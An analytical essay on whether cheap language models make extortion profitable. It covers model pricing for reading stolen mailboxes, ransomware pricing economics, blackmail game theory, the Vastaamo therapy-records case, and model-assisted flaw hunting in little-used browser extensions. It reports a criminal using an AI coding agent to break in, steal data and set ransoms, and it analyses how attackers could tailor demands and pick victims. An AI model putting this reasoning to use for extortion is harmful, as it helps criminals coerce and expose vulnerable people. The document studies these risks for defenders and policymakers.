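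Most of these attributes would be useless for extortion. A speaker's gender is seldom a secret, and Reddit users chose to publish their posts. The studies make it more plausible that a model could understand a stranger's mailbox, but none tests whether it can pick out a fact the owner would pay to hide.

### Had the models already seen the emails?

The Enron emails have been public for more than twenty years, so a model's training data may include them. Huang, Shao and Chang (2022) note in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* that the emails are part of the Pile, a large public collection of training text.

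Newer models have memorized some of the data in the Enron emails. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) asked three open-weight models for the email addresses of 200 people in the emails, excluding addresses that followed an obvious pattern from the person's name. Given several attempts, the largest model produced 15.5% of the addresses and the smallest 0.5%. After further training on unrelated trivia, the largest produced 37%. As a control, the researchers also asked for the addresses of invented people, and the models never produced any of them.

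A model might find the affair more easily if its training data included information about these people. That is a reason for caution about the result, though remembering an address is very different from working out a relationship. Memorisation is less likely to explain the other results, because the phone photos were private and the government released the scanned pages only about two months before the paper appeared.

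The photo test has a different weakness because it covers only one computer scientist's phone. In all of the tests, the researchers decided what counted as sensitive, and none measured whether anyone would pay.

### What reading a mailbox costs in late 2026

Carlini and colleagues expected models to become cheaper, and prices have since fallen. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median price of a million input tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. That median includes both strong and weak models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) instead estimates that the price of a fixed level of capability falls by 71% a year, halving in less than seven months. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* had earlier estimated a drop of more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, which fits this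 rate.

The saving comes mainly from switching to newer models, because developers seldom cut the price of existing ones. OpenAI's *Pricing* still lists a 2023 version of GPT-4 at $30 per million input tokens. But in July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest GPT-5.6 model, by about 80% three weeks after introducing it, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Axios mentions efficiency gains and pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models.

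Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the successor to the model that found the affair, cost Carlini and colleagues $3 per million input tokens. If the earlier model cost the same, the mailbox test's total of about $3,000 implies roughly 7 million tokens per mailbox. The table shows what it would cost to read that much with these newer models, at the standard prices in OpenAI's list and in Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*. It leaves out the cost of the models' answers, which are short compared with the mail.

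| Model | Price per million input tokens | Cost of reading one mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet in 2025 | $3.00 | $21 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, up to 100,000 tokens at a time | $0.10 | $0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, short inputs | $0.20 | $1.40 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, more than 100,000 tokens at a time | $0.50 | $3.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra, short inputs | $10.00 | $70 |

A mailbox that cost about $20 to read in 2025 now costs between $0.70 and $3.50 with a cheap model. Both companies charge half as much for work that can wait. As a rough check, eighteen months of price falls at 71% a year would bring $20 down to about $3. The $2 in the earlier invented example was about right. Paying a person $67 to skim the same mailbox would now cost at least 19 times as much as using the model.

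Searching stolen files for passwords with a model is hardly cheaper than it was in 2025. Low-cost models then cost $0.10 to $0.15 per million input tokens, and Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10. However, the cheapest models are now much better at interpreting text.

Recordings and images also cost less to process. At Google's prices for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the 680 Enron calls would cost about $2.20 instead of up to $15, if the model used as many tokens as before. Google charges about $0.0011 to read an image with one of its other models, so the million web images would cost $1,100, not counting the model's answers. That is about $92 for each of the 12 real finds, which is still a lot for a bank document that may be out of date.

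This assumes that the cheap models can do the work. Anthropic says that Haiku 4.5 matched Claude Sonnet 4 on coding, computer use and agent tasks, and that Haiku 5.5 is a significant step up from Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4 is newer than the model that found the affair, so Haiku 5.5 could probably find it too, although skill at coding is only indirect evidence of how well a model reads personal mail.

Few models, if any, can take in a mailbox of 7 million tokens at once, so the attacker has to split it. At the lowest price in the table, each part can hold about 200 emails of 2,000 characters, which makes at least 70 parts. The wife's emails might be in one part and the lover's in another, so the model might not connect them. Larger parts would help, but cheap models can be poor at recalling details from long texts. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna scored 41.3% on a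 test of this, while the more expensive GPT-5.5 scored 81.5%.

Du and colleagues got around the length limit by having their system read a few posts at a time and keep a running profile. That worked for people with more than 1,500 comments. The method works less well when a message looks trivial until a later one explains it, because the system may already have left the earlier message out of the profile. An attacker could pay for a better model to avoid this, but reading the whole mailbox with GPT-6 Astra would cost $70, slightly more than paying a person to skim it.

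## Does reading stolen files make companies pay more?

An extortionist who reads a company's stolen files may learn how much the company is already willing to pay and demand that amount instead of guessing. The files may also contain something damaging enough to make the company willing to pay more. Research on ransom prices suggests that better information is worth money to criminals, but there is much less evidence that it persuades companies to pay when they would otherwise refuse.

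### One price or many

Price discrimination means charging customers different prices according to what each is willing to pay. In its most extreme form, every customer pays close to their maximum. *An economic analysis of ransomware and its welfare consequences* (Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Cartwright, 2020) applies this idea to ransomware. It treats the criminals as a monopolist because only they can sell victims the key to their files. The most a victim will pay depends on how much they need the files, whether they have a backup and whether they trust the criminals to keep a bargain.

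A group that can't tell which victims would pay more has to ask them all for the same amount. If the ransom is p and the share of victims willing to pay it is Q(p), the income per victim is p × Q(p). The group can find the best ransom by trying different amounts. If it raises the ransom from $300 to $350 and the share who pay falls from 40% to 35%, income rises from $120 to $122.50 per victim.

Hernandez-Castro and his co-authors estimated Q(p) from a survey of 149 people at the University of Kent, whose average age was 24. The single ransom that would bring in the most money was about £950, or £99 per victim, even though only about 10% would pay it. More than 40% would pay a ransom of £150, but it would bring in only about £60 per victim. A low payment rate therefore doesn't prove that an extortion business is failing.

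The researchers then supposed that criminals could pick out the fifth of victims who valued their files most. Charging those victims £950 and the others £100 to £200 would raise income by about a third. The gain is limited because most of the money comes from the few people with valuable files, who already pay the high price.

The amounts are doubtful. They are based on how much compensation people said they would want for losing their files, which averaged £719. When people were asked what they would pay to get their files back, the average was £103. The survey was also about personal files, so it can't show what a company would pay.

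To apply the same reasoning to companies, suppose a group has stolen data from ten of them. Six would pay nothing to keep their data private, and the other four would pay at most $50,000, $100,000, $200,000 and $400,000.

| Demand | Companies that pay | Income |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 from each | 4 | $200,000 |
| $100,000 from each | 3 | $300,000 |
| $200,000 from each | 2 | $400,000 |
| $400,000 from each | 1 | $400,000 |
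| Each company's own maximum | 4 | $750,000 |

Tailored demands bring in 88% more than the best uniform demand, although no company has become more willing to pay and the same six still refuse. The gain depends on correctly judging how much the richest victim will pay. If the group asks that company for $500,000 and it refuses, total income falls to $350,000, less than the uniform demand would have earned. Asking too little is safer, since demands set at 80% of each company's maximum would still bring in $600,000.

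A group that has asked for too much can also offer a discount. The 2017 version of the pricing study, *Economic Analysis of Ransomware*, advised against this on theoretical grounds, because other victims would hear of the discount and hold out for one too. Many groups haggle anyway. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) examined 237 negotiation transcripts from 23 groups. No victim paid in conversations of ten messages or fewer. Of the 22 victims whose conversations ran to more than 100 messages, ten paid, and the median discount in those conversations was 66%. LockBit 3.0, which seldom gave discounts, was paid in 3 of 45 negotiations, while Akira was paid in about a third of 61.

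Victims who keep talking may have been more inclined to pay from the start, so the transcripts can't show that haggling causes payment. They do show that groups can try to find the most a victim will pay without opening the files. Reading the files is therefore probably worth less than the table suggests, though it could reduce the haggling.

### What neither side knows

Criminals who threaten to publish data often don't know what it is worth to the victim. Meurs, Cartwright and Cartwright (2023) give several reasons in *Double-sided Information Asymmetry in Double Extortion Ransomware*: the files may be in a foreign language, there may be millions of them, and an outsider can't easily tell which are sensitive. The victim knows what its data is worth, but often can't tell whether the criminals took any, because they deleted the logs or nobody had set up the monitoring properly.

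One model of ransomware estimates how much criminals lose by not knowing which companies have sensitive data. The most a company would pay is the cost of recovering its files without the decryption key, plus the harm from a leak, minus the legal and other costs of paying. In one example, two-thirds of companies have sensitive data. For them, these amounts are 3, 4 and 1 in arbitrary units, so they would pay up to 6. For the rest, the harm from a leak is only 2, so they would pay up to 4.

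If two-thirds of victims would pay 6 and the rest would pay only 4, a group that can't tell them apart earns an average of 4 per victim whichever amount it demands. If it could tell them apart, it would earn 5.33. In the full model, which also includes attacks where the theft failed and a small cost of proving a successful theft, not being able to tell victims apart lowers the group's expected income by 18%. Two other examples give losses of 23% and 20%.

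A group that could value stolen data perfectly would earn between 23% and 30% more than one that treated all victims alike. These are best cases for the criminals, because Meurs and his co-authors calculated them for the mix of victims where a group loses the most money by not knowing what the data is worth. If nearly all companies had sensitive data, or nearly none did, the group would lose little by treating them alike.

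DragonForce can charge affiliates 20% or more of the ransom for analysing stolen data. At 20%, the service must raise the ransom by more than 25% for the affiliate to earn more. A fee that size would use up most or all of the gain in the model, though the model's numbers are invented and the fee also covers other help.

Reading the files can also help criminals prove that they have them, because an accurate account of what the documents contain is more convincing than a list of file names. Criminals have often bluffed about stealing data. *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) describes how attackers signal a theft, sometimes falsely, to justify a larger demand. Bluffing is probably rarer now, since 94% of the incidents in 2025 involved data theft, according to Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion*.

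### How groups sized up a company before language models

Criminals could tailor their demands without language models. *Ransomware Economics*, by Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, reports that criminals looked up a company's annual revenue in commercial databases such as ZoomInfo. They could also search the stolen files for the victim's insurance policy, which might show how much an insurer would cover.

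Some ransomware made cruder estimates. GandCrab adjusted its demand to the types of files it found and the size of the database. The criminals behind Shade used remote-access software to spy on victims' finances before naming a price. Hernandez-Castro and his co-authors considered this a poor method because it was too slow and made the criminals easier to trace. *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (2021) adds that attackers could combine shareholder reports with up-to-date accounts and business plans from the victim's network, but that finding and interpreting private documents took effort. Groups such as Karakurt had people who did this work by hand.

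*Ransomware Economics* gives some idea of how much this information was worth. It covers 382 attacks on companies between 2019 and 2022 that the victims reported to the Dutch police or took to an incident-response firm. Among companies that paid a ransom, and allowing for other differences, insured companies paid 2.7 times as much as uninsured ones, and companies whose data had been stolen paid 4.4 times as much as those whose data had not (the abstract gives 5.5). But neither insurance nor data theft significantly affected whether a company paid. The larger 2025 study, which draws on the same records, also found that data theft was associated with smaller discounts but did not significantly change the chance of payment.

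That pattern suggests that stolen data makes companies that would pay anyway pay more, but does little to persuade others to pay. But the payments may also be higher because criminals try harder to steal data from companies they expect to pay well. Most of these victims had also lost access to their files, so the ransom paid for a decryption key as well as the criminals' silence. The studies recorded whether criminals had stolen the data, but not whether anyone had read it.

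### What groups have done with models

The best-documented case is from 2025. Anthropic's August threat report (Anthropic, 2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from organisations and extort them. The agent also did much of the work of breaking in. The Japan Times (2025) reported at least 17 victims in a single month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

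The Hacker News (2025) reports that a criminal running an extortion campaign let a language model decide which data to take and had it analyse the victims' finances to set the ransoms, which ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. The model also sorted the stolen data and extracted thousands of individual records with personal and financial details. The ransom figures are only what the criminal demanded, so they don't show whether the analysis led anyone to pay more.

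By mid-2026, established ransomware groups were sending victims legal analyses written with AI, according to lawyers at the firm Kennedys in *Ransomware's new AI tactic could inflate cyber claims* (Snape, 2026). The analyses list the data the groups say they stole and set out the fines and lawsuits that could follow. The lawyers had begun to see them only in the previous couple of months, and one said the practice was not yet widespread.

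The groups may not have read much of the stolen data before writing these analyses. One analysis gave the maximum fines possible in theory, without accounting for the kind of data involved or what a regulator would count in the company's favour. The lawyers didn't know how the groups had produced the analyses, or whether they had the files they described. A model could write something similar from general knowledge of what companies in an industry usually store. That would cost almost nothing, but a company's lawyers could check it against the files. Including real details is also risky for the criminals, because naming specific folders can show investigators where to look.

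The boldest claims come from a group called TITAN, which says its AI system sorts stolen documents by confidentiality, picks out the most embarrassing ones, looks for signs of tax evasion and calculates the largest ransom the victim can certainly afford. TITAN says the system runs on the group's own machines and processes up to 700 gigabytes in under an hour. *ИИ-вымогатели* ("AI extortionists"; Samusenko, 2026), an article in the newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, reports these claims as relayed by the security firm Positive Technologies. TITAN has an interest in frightening victims, and Positive Technologies sells a product for classifying company data, which its analyst recommends in the article.

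A rough calculation casts doubt on the claimed speed. If 1% of the 700 gigabytes is text, that is about 7 billion characters, or 1.75 billion tokens. Reading them in an hour would require processing nearly 500,000 tokens a second. Assuming one server could process 20,000 a second, the group would need about 25 servers. It is more plausible that ordinary software sorts the files by name and type and the model reads a small selection, in which case the claim might be true of sorting the 700 gigabytes but not of reading them.

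The group has little need for such speed, since one of those servers could read all the text in about a day, and victims in the Dutch records who negotiated did so for an average of 111 hours. Reading everything would cost only $175 to $875 at the $0.10 to $0.50 per million tokens that cheap commercial models charge. A person spending ten seconds on every 2,000 characters would need about 9,700 hours, which would cost around $70,000 at the US minimum wage. Before language models, a group would have had to read a sample and hope that it included the important files.

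The claim about the largest affordable ransom has a different weakness. A company's accounts can show how much it is able to pay, but not how much it would pay to keep a particular document private. That depends on its directors, its lawyers and whether they believe the criminals.

Members of another group, The Gentlemen, discussed using their own models to search stolen data for the files that would put the most pressure on victims. Samusenko reports that their chats became public after a leak from a hosting company that rented them servers. The Gentlemen accounted for 8% of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026. But her account describes only a discussion, so it is weaker evidence than the Anthropic case, where a model did this work.

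### Fewer companies pay for silence

Only 15% of Coveware's clients who faced data-only extortion in the second quarter of 2026 paid, a historic low, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). The figure was 19% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows*, and Coveware estimates that close to 25% paid in Cl0p's first mass campaign in 2021. The overall payment rate, which includes attacks with encryption, also fell to a record low in the second quarter of 2026, so it must have been below the 23% of the third quarter of 2025.

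At a rate of 15%, two or three of the 17 victims in the Anthropic case would have paid.

Companies that lose access to their files pay much more often than those whose data is only stolen. In Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026*, 48% of the organisations whose data criminals had encrypted said they paid, close to the average of the past four years. Sophos ran a survey, while Coveware counts its own clients, who have a specialist advising them, so the difference in method may explain part of the gap. Still, the gap fits Coveware's view, reported in SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Groups May Pivot Back to Encryption as Data Theft Tactics Falter*, that data theft alone no longer pays well and that groups may go back to encryption.

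Between the first and second quarters of 2026, the median payment in Coveware's cases halved to $150,000, while the average rose by 176% to $1.88 million. Coveware attributes the rise mainly to a few very large payments for stolen data, many of them from law firms whose sensitive legal records the Silent Ransom Group had threatened to publish. The share of cases involving larger companies also rose, from 14% to 19%, according to Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review* (2026).

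The survey from Kent suggested that extortion can be very profitable when few victims pay but some pay a great deal. Cheap attacks on many companies can also be profitable. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) says that Akira demanded smaller ransoms from mid-sized companies and got paid more often than average. But income per victim probably fell across the industry in 2025, since traced payments barely changed while the number of claimed victims, though inflated, rose by half.

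### Would better evidence change a refusal?

A company that pays for silence is buying a lower chance of a leak. Leaving aside legal costs and any reluctance to fund criminals, the most it should pay is:

value of silence = harm from a leak × (chance of a leak if it refuses − chance of a leak if it pays)

Reading the stolen files can show how much harm a leak would do, but it can't make the criminals' promise to delete them any more believable. Suppose a leak would cost the company $1 million, and the company thinks the chance of a leak is 90% if it refuses to pay and 60% if it pays. Reducing the risk by that much is worth $300,000. If the criminals find a file that would double the harm, the same reduction is worth $600,000. But if the company thinks a leak is equally likely whether it pays or not, paying gains it nothing, however damaging the file is.

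Companies have good reasons to doubt criminals' promises to delete stolen data. When police took down LockBit in February 2024, they found that the group had kept data it had promised to delete. Advisers had been telling victims that LockBit had a strong financial incentive to keep its word. In June 2026, criminals stole the customer records of many companies from one software supplier. Somebody reportedly paid to have the data deleted, but a different group had kept samples and the victims' names. Coveware believes that examples like these are making companies less willing to pay. SC Media's *Cyber extortion success rate declining* quotes it as saying that paying to suppress stolen data has "de minimis to zero utility".

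The Dutch records contain less evidence of criminals breaking their promises after being paid. Of 119 companies that paid, nine faced further demands, and none of those demands concerned data that the group had failed to delete. However, criminals can keep a copy for years without using it, and a victim would have no way of knowing. Victims who had paid LockBit found out only through police intervention that it had kept their data.

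Distrust of the criminals probably explains more refusals to pay than doubts about how much harm a leak would do. According to Coveware, victims of Cl0p's first campaign had little confidence that they could work out what had been stolen, and many saw payment as a practical way to make the problem go away. A detailed report on the stolen files would remove some of that uncertainty, which would frighten a company with something serious to hide but might reassure one that had feared worse.

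Criminals could also use what they find to make a leak more harmful, for example by sending the relevant pages to a customer or business partner. Companies that still think payment might prevent the leak would then pay more. None of these studies compares companies that received an analysis of their own files with similar companies that received an ordinary threat, so the size of any effect is unknown.

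The payments by law firms are the strongest evidence that the contents of stolen files can still be worth a lot of money. The Silent Ransom Group could guess without a language model that law firms keep their clients' secrets. A model would be more useful against an ordinary manufacturer or retailer, where one damaging email might be hidden among millions of invoices.

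## Would private individuals pay to keep a secret?

Ransomware groups turned away from private individuals in the late 2010s, but if Carlini is right that nearly everybody has something a blackmailer could use, language models that read stolen data cheaply might make them targets again. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, defined blackmail in *An Economic Analysis of Threats and Their Illegality* (1993) as a threat to expose information unless someone hands over money or something else of value. A blackmailer who finds damaging information still has to make the threat and get the victim to pay.

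### From a secret to a payment

Before the criminal earns anything, five things have to be true of the same victim:

- The victim has a damaging secret, and the stolen files contain it.
- The model recognises it.
- The victim believes that the criminal has it and will expose it.
- The victim has the money and a way to send it.
- The victim expects payment to end the matter, or at least to make exposure much less likely.

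Carlini's claim is about whether a secret exists. The share of victims who pay (q in the earlier formula) is the product of the rates for all five conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that everybody has a secret and the model finds half of them. Half of those victims believe the threat, half of the believers can pay, and 5% of those who can pay decide to. Then q is 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05, or about 0.6%, or one victim in 160.

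The claim about secrets is probably true if a secret is anything a person would rather keep quiet. Carlini and colleagues use roughly that standard, looking for sensitive information that the person would not want revealed. Information that someone would pay several hundred dollars to hide is much rarer. Hardly anyone would care that a 50-year-old accountant once cheated in a school exam. An affair is worth little to a blackmailer if the spouse already knows, and a plan to change jobs stops being a secret when the person resigns. So the model has to work out what happened, who must not find out, and whether that person would still mind.

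One affair was reported from the 150 Enron mailboxes. At that rate, if everyone with such a secret paid $500, a blackmailer would earn an average of $3.33 per mailbox, about what it can cost to read one with a cheap model. This rough estimate may be too low, because these were work accounts and a personal phone probably contains more secrets.

Someone who dreads exposure may still be unable to pay, because they don't have $500 to spare or don't know how to buy cryptocurrency.

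### Why pay a blackmailer at all?

A blackmailer gains nothing directly by carrying out the threat. Once the secret is out, nobody will pay to keep it, and exposing it takes effort and may help the police. Daniel Ellsberg, in a 1959 lecture reprinted as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), described a threat as a game in which the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can then accept the outcome or punish the victim. Punishing the victim usually hurts the threatener too, so a threat is implausible from the start.

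Ellsberg listed four ways to make a threat more plausible. Threateners can commit irrevocably to carrying it out, put up something they will forfeit if they back down, leave the victim unsure of what would be rational, or appear irrational. He concluded that successful blackmail is an art that logic cannot fully explain, because the outcome depends on how each side sees the risks.

The other problem is that a blackmailer who has been paid still has the secret and can ask for more. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) analyses both problems together. In its model, the blackmailer can't commit to carrying out the threat if the victim refuses, or to holding back if the victim pays. If exposing the secret would leave the blackmailer even slightly worse off, the victim pays nothing.

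If the blackmailer would benefit from exposing the secret, the result depends on whether both sides know which demand will be the last. Shavell and Spier found that if they do, the victim never pays and the blackmailer carries out the threat. After the last demand, the blackmailer has no future payments to lose and exposes the secret anyway, so the victim has no reason to pay. That makes the demand before it effectively the last one, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. If there is no fixed end, the victim may keep paying, because the blackmailer would lose future income by exposing the secret.

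A victim who thinks clearly will treat the first payment as the possible start of a series. Suppose exposure would do $10,000 worth of harm. A single $500 payment is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of exposure by more than 5 percentage points. But if each payment has an 80% chance of leading to another demand for the same amount, a victim who keeps paying will pay five times on average, or $2,500 in total. Paying is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of exposure by more than 25 points.

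### Does automation make the threat more believable?

A language model could write thousands of messages revealing people's secrets to their spouses or employers, and sending each one costs almost nothing. This removes most of the labour that might stop a criminal from exposing people who refuse to pay. The criminal still faces legal risk, because each exposure is another crime and may leave more evidence.

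Exposing a victim earns the criminal nothing directly, even if it takes no money or effort, so the criminal needs some other reason to do it. The most likely one is that other victims take notice. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when extortion works, points out that a threat can affect people beyond the two parties. For example, a group that publishes a company's files on its leak site is also warning its next victims. But individuals whom a criminal blackmails privately don't know about one another, so exposing one of them to her husband teaches the others nothing. The criminal could publish the secrets openly, but that would also attract the police and the press.

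A criminal could also claim that a program will publish the secret automatically unless the victim pays, which would be a modern version of Ellsberg's irrevocable commitment. The victim can't check whether such a program exists, and someone who doesn't know any secret can make the same claim.

Automation probably worsens the problem of repeated demands. A human blackmailer with many victims has limited time and may move on after a payment. A program can keep every file and send another demand next month at almost no cost, so a victim has more reason to expect one. Ransomware groups try to reassure companies by building a reputation for keeping their word, but that is harder with individuals, who pay in secret and are unlikely to vouch for the blackmailer.

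Language models make it easier for blackmailers to carry out their threats, so refusing to pay is more likely to lead to exposure. They also make it easier to demand money again from victims who have paid, which makes paying less attractive. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger.

### Threats with no secret behind them

Sextortion is a threat to publish sexual images or videos of someone unless they pay. Some offenders have real images, but others send the same threat to millions of email addresses without having any, which makes their emails a useful comparison for tailored blackmail.

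*Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Romiti, 2019) studied 4.3 million sextortion emails caught by a security company's filter. The senders typically claimed to have infected the recipient's device and recorded compromising videos. The researchers found 12,533 Bitcoin addresses in the emails, of which 245 had received money. They then added other addresses that the same people appeared to control, and excluded transfers that didn't look like victims' payments. This gave about 2,300 payments between June 2018 and April 2019, worth at least $1.3 million in total, or roughly $577 on average.

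Dividing the payments by the emails would not give a payment rate, because the filter stopped every email in the collection and the money came from people who had received other copies. The researchers estimated that renting a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to send 100 million emails a month would have cost about $10,000 a month, or $110,000 over the eleven months. That would leave a profit of about $1.2 million before the costs of writing the emails and cashing out.

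If the spammers really sent that many emails, about one in 480,000 led to a payment. If each email cost a hundredth of a cent to send, they would have broken even at one payment per 5.8 million emails. These rates are only as accurate as the assumed volume, but they show that a bluff can be profitable even when very few recipients pay.

The spammers adjusted their prices crudely by language, asking for an average of $745 in English, $500 in Korean, $288 in Polish and $249 in Spanish. Many emails included one of the recipient's passwords as apparent proof of the hack, and about half of the passwords the researchers sampled turned up in public data from old breaches. Surprisingly, the spammers didn't ask for more when they included a password. They also reused the same Bitcoin addresses across different campaigns and languages, so they could not easily tell which threats worked best.

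These victims paid although the criminal had no secret, so belief in the threat can be enough. This is a problem for tailored blackmail, which has to earn more than a bluff to justify breaking into mailboxes and reading them. The spammers' estimated income was about 12 times what they spent on sending. To match that ratio, an attacker who spends $2 reading each mailbox would have to make an average of $24 per victim. At $577 per payment, about 4% of victims would have to pay.

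People learn to ignore bluffs. A message that accurately describes an affair is much harder to dismiss, so it should persuade a far larger share of recipients, though the spam figures can't show how much larger.

### Real secrets and about 20 payments

The best evidence on real secrets comes from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider. In November 2018, Aleksanteri Kivimäki broke into its systems and downloaded its patient database. He first tried to extort the company, as Krebs on Security's *Hacker Charged With Extorting Online Psychotherapy Service* (2022) describes. He asked for about €450,000, which he called less than €10 per patient, and threatened to publish 100 patient profiles a day until the company cooperated. (With about 33,000 patients, it was closer to €14 each. Prosecutors later valued the demand at about €370,000.)

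Vastaamo refused, so in 2020 he turned to the patients. Dark Reading's *Hacker Sentenced After Years of Extorting Psychotherapy Patients* reports that he demanded €200 from each, rising to €500 if they didn't pay within 24 hours. If everyone had paid €200, he would have collected more than €4 million. He needed about 11% of them to pay that amount to make as much as he had asked from the company.

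About 20 patients paid, according to prosecutors quoted by Journal-News. The court convicted him of 20 completed acts of aggravated blackmail and 20,745 attempts, which gives a payment rate of just under 0.1%. If each of the 20 paid once, he made between €4,000 and €10,000. Others may have paid without telling the police, but even ten times as many payments would have brought in no more than €100,000.

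Several conditions were unusually favourable for payment. Therapy notes are about as sensitive as personal records get, and the attacker didn't need a model to find them. Patients had good reason to believe he would publish their notes, because he had already published other patients' records to put pressure on a company. Many people could afford €200. The obstacles were probably the 24-hour deadline, the need to pay in Bitcoin, and doubt that payment would stop someone who had already published records.

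The publicity may also have made patients less willing to pay. They knew that thousands of others had received the same message, which made it easier to go to the police and to talk about it. Someone threatened privately over an affair has no fellow victims and might be more likely to pay quietly. Kivimäki also asked everybody for the same amount, whatever their notes contained. A model could have picked out the patients with the most to lose and asked wealthy ones for more. The Vastaamo case therefore shows how people responded to blackmail over real secrets, but not how they would respond to threats tailored to them.

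In April 2024 a district court sentenced him to six years and three months in prison, after what BBC's *Hacker jailed for blackmailing therapy patients* called the largest criminal trial in Finnish history. The appeal court released him in autumn 2025 while it considered the case, then raised his sentence to six years and eleven months in February 2026. When the Supreme Court refused him leave to appeal in July 2026, the police were looking for him and his lawyer thought he was abroad, according to Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026). A long sentence is a weaker deterrent if the offender can avoid serving it, though he had already spent a long time in custody for a gain of a few thousand euros.

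### How many victims would have to pay?

An attacker who reads every victim's files breaks even, before fixed costs, when the share of victims who pay equals the cost per victim divided by the average payment. The table uses the mailbox prices from late 2026 and leaves out the cost of getting into the victim's computer. The $17 row is a reading cost of $2 plus the invented $15 for contact and collection.

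| Cost per victim | Share who must pay if each pays $213 (€200) | If each pays $577 | If each pays $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.70 (cheapest reading) | 0.33% | 0.12% | 0.01% |
| $3.50 (reading in larger parts) | 1.6% | 0.61% | 0.07% |
| $17 (reading, contact and collection) | 8% | 2.9% | 0.34% |
| $70 (reading with a top model) | 33% | 12% | 1.4% |

At Vastaamo's payment rate of just under 0.1%, a demand of €500 brings in about 51 cents per victim, which is less than any of the costs in the first two columns. With payments of $577, tailored blackmail would need a payment rate about six times Vastaamo's to cover a cost of $3.50 per victim, and about 30 times Vastaamo's to cover $17.

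Contacting only the most promising tenth of victims would cut the average cost per victim from $17 to $3.50. But all the payments would have to come from that tenth, so about 6% of the people contacted would have to pay, which is still about 60 times the rate at Vastaamo.

If larger demands raised the average payment to $5,000, Vastaamo's payment rate would be enough to cover a cost of $3.50 per victim. Few people could pay that much at short notice, so the rate would probably be lower unless the attacker chose victims well. Language models that read mail cheaply could help most with that choice, because a mailbox that reveals a secret may also reveal a salary, a share portfolio or a public position. As with companies, most of the income would probably come from a few wealthy people with a lot to lose.

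There is therefore little evidence that nearly everyone is a profitable target. More plausibly, language models could help criminals find the few people who are.

### Harm that doesn't show up as revenue

The 20 payments Kivimäki received greatly understate the harm he did. About 24,000 people filed criminal complaints, a record for Finland, according to The Independent. A lawyer for about 1,500 of the victims said that at least a few had killed themselves because of the sensitive information in the leaked files. Newsday reported that the court called the crimes "ruthless" and "very damaging", given the victims' psychological state. Kaleva's *Vakuutusoikeus korotti yli kymmenen Vastaamo-uhrin kärsimyskorvauksia* (2026) reports that the Finnish Insurance Court raised 11 victims' compensation for suffering as late as June 2026.

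Almost all of this harm fell on people who never paid. The attacker's income depends on the few who do, but fear and exposure affect everyone he threatens, and he suffers none of that harm himself. He eventually published information about some 33,000 people, and a court ruling cannot make it secret again.

Cheaper reading could make this imbalance worse. If payments average $577 and the attacker contacts everyone whose files the model reads, a scheme that costs $70 per victim breaks even if about one victim in 8 pays. At $3.50 per victim, one in 165 is enough, and at $0.70, about one in 820. So as costs fall, schemes that frighten more people for each payment become viable. Criminals may also try schemes that turn out to lose money, since they can't know the payment rate in advance and a failed attempt costs them little. The victims of those schemes would be just as frightened, and some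 would have their secrets exposed.

People can also feel this fear when no criminal has contacted them. Shavell argues that outlawing blackmail benefits society because people can then speak and act freely, without worrying about having to pay to keep lawful but embarrassing facts secret. Someone who expects that software will one day read their messages might avoid writing to a friend about an illness, or put off seeing a therapist.

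## Do little-used software and minor break-ins become worth attacking?

Criminals need a way into a computer before they can read its files. Searching little-used software for a way in has seldom been worthwhile, because having fewer users reduces the number of victims much more than it reduces the cost of an attack. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker first has to work out how a program operates, whether it has 1,000 users or a million.

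Suppose a specialist needs one week, at $5,000, to attack a small program with 1,000 users, and 20 weeks, at $100,000, to attack a well-tested one with 10 million users. The attack costs $5 per user for the small program and one cent per user for the popular one.

Honest researchers have neglected small programs too. Large projects often offer rewards for reporting flaws, called bug bounties, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. Small projects rarely have anyone to report a flaw to, and finding a flaw in them earns little recognition. Little-used software may therefore contain many simple flaws that nobody has looked for.

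### Two hundred browser extensions

Carlini and colleagues tested this on 200 extensions (small add-ons) for Google's Chrome browser, each with fewer than 1,000 users. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the code and report any flaws. Running the model cost $270, or $1.35 per extension. It reported 54 flaws, and the researchers confirmed 19 by hand. Three were severe and 16 were of medium severity. The model was wrong more often about severe flaws, where only 3 of its 13 reports were real.

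The model therefore cost $90 per severe flaw. An attacker who could reach 1,000 users would recover that by earning nine cents from each. But somebody also has to check whether the reported flaws are real. The researchers first asked the model to show this by building working attacks, but models could not yet do so. The table adds an invented $50 for each report that a person checks.

| Reports checked by a person | Cost per severe flaw | Income needed per user if the attack reaches 1,000 | If it reaches 100 |
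|---|---|---|---|
| None | $90 | $0.09 | $0.90 |
| The 13 reports of severe flaws | $307 | $0.31 | $3.07 |
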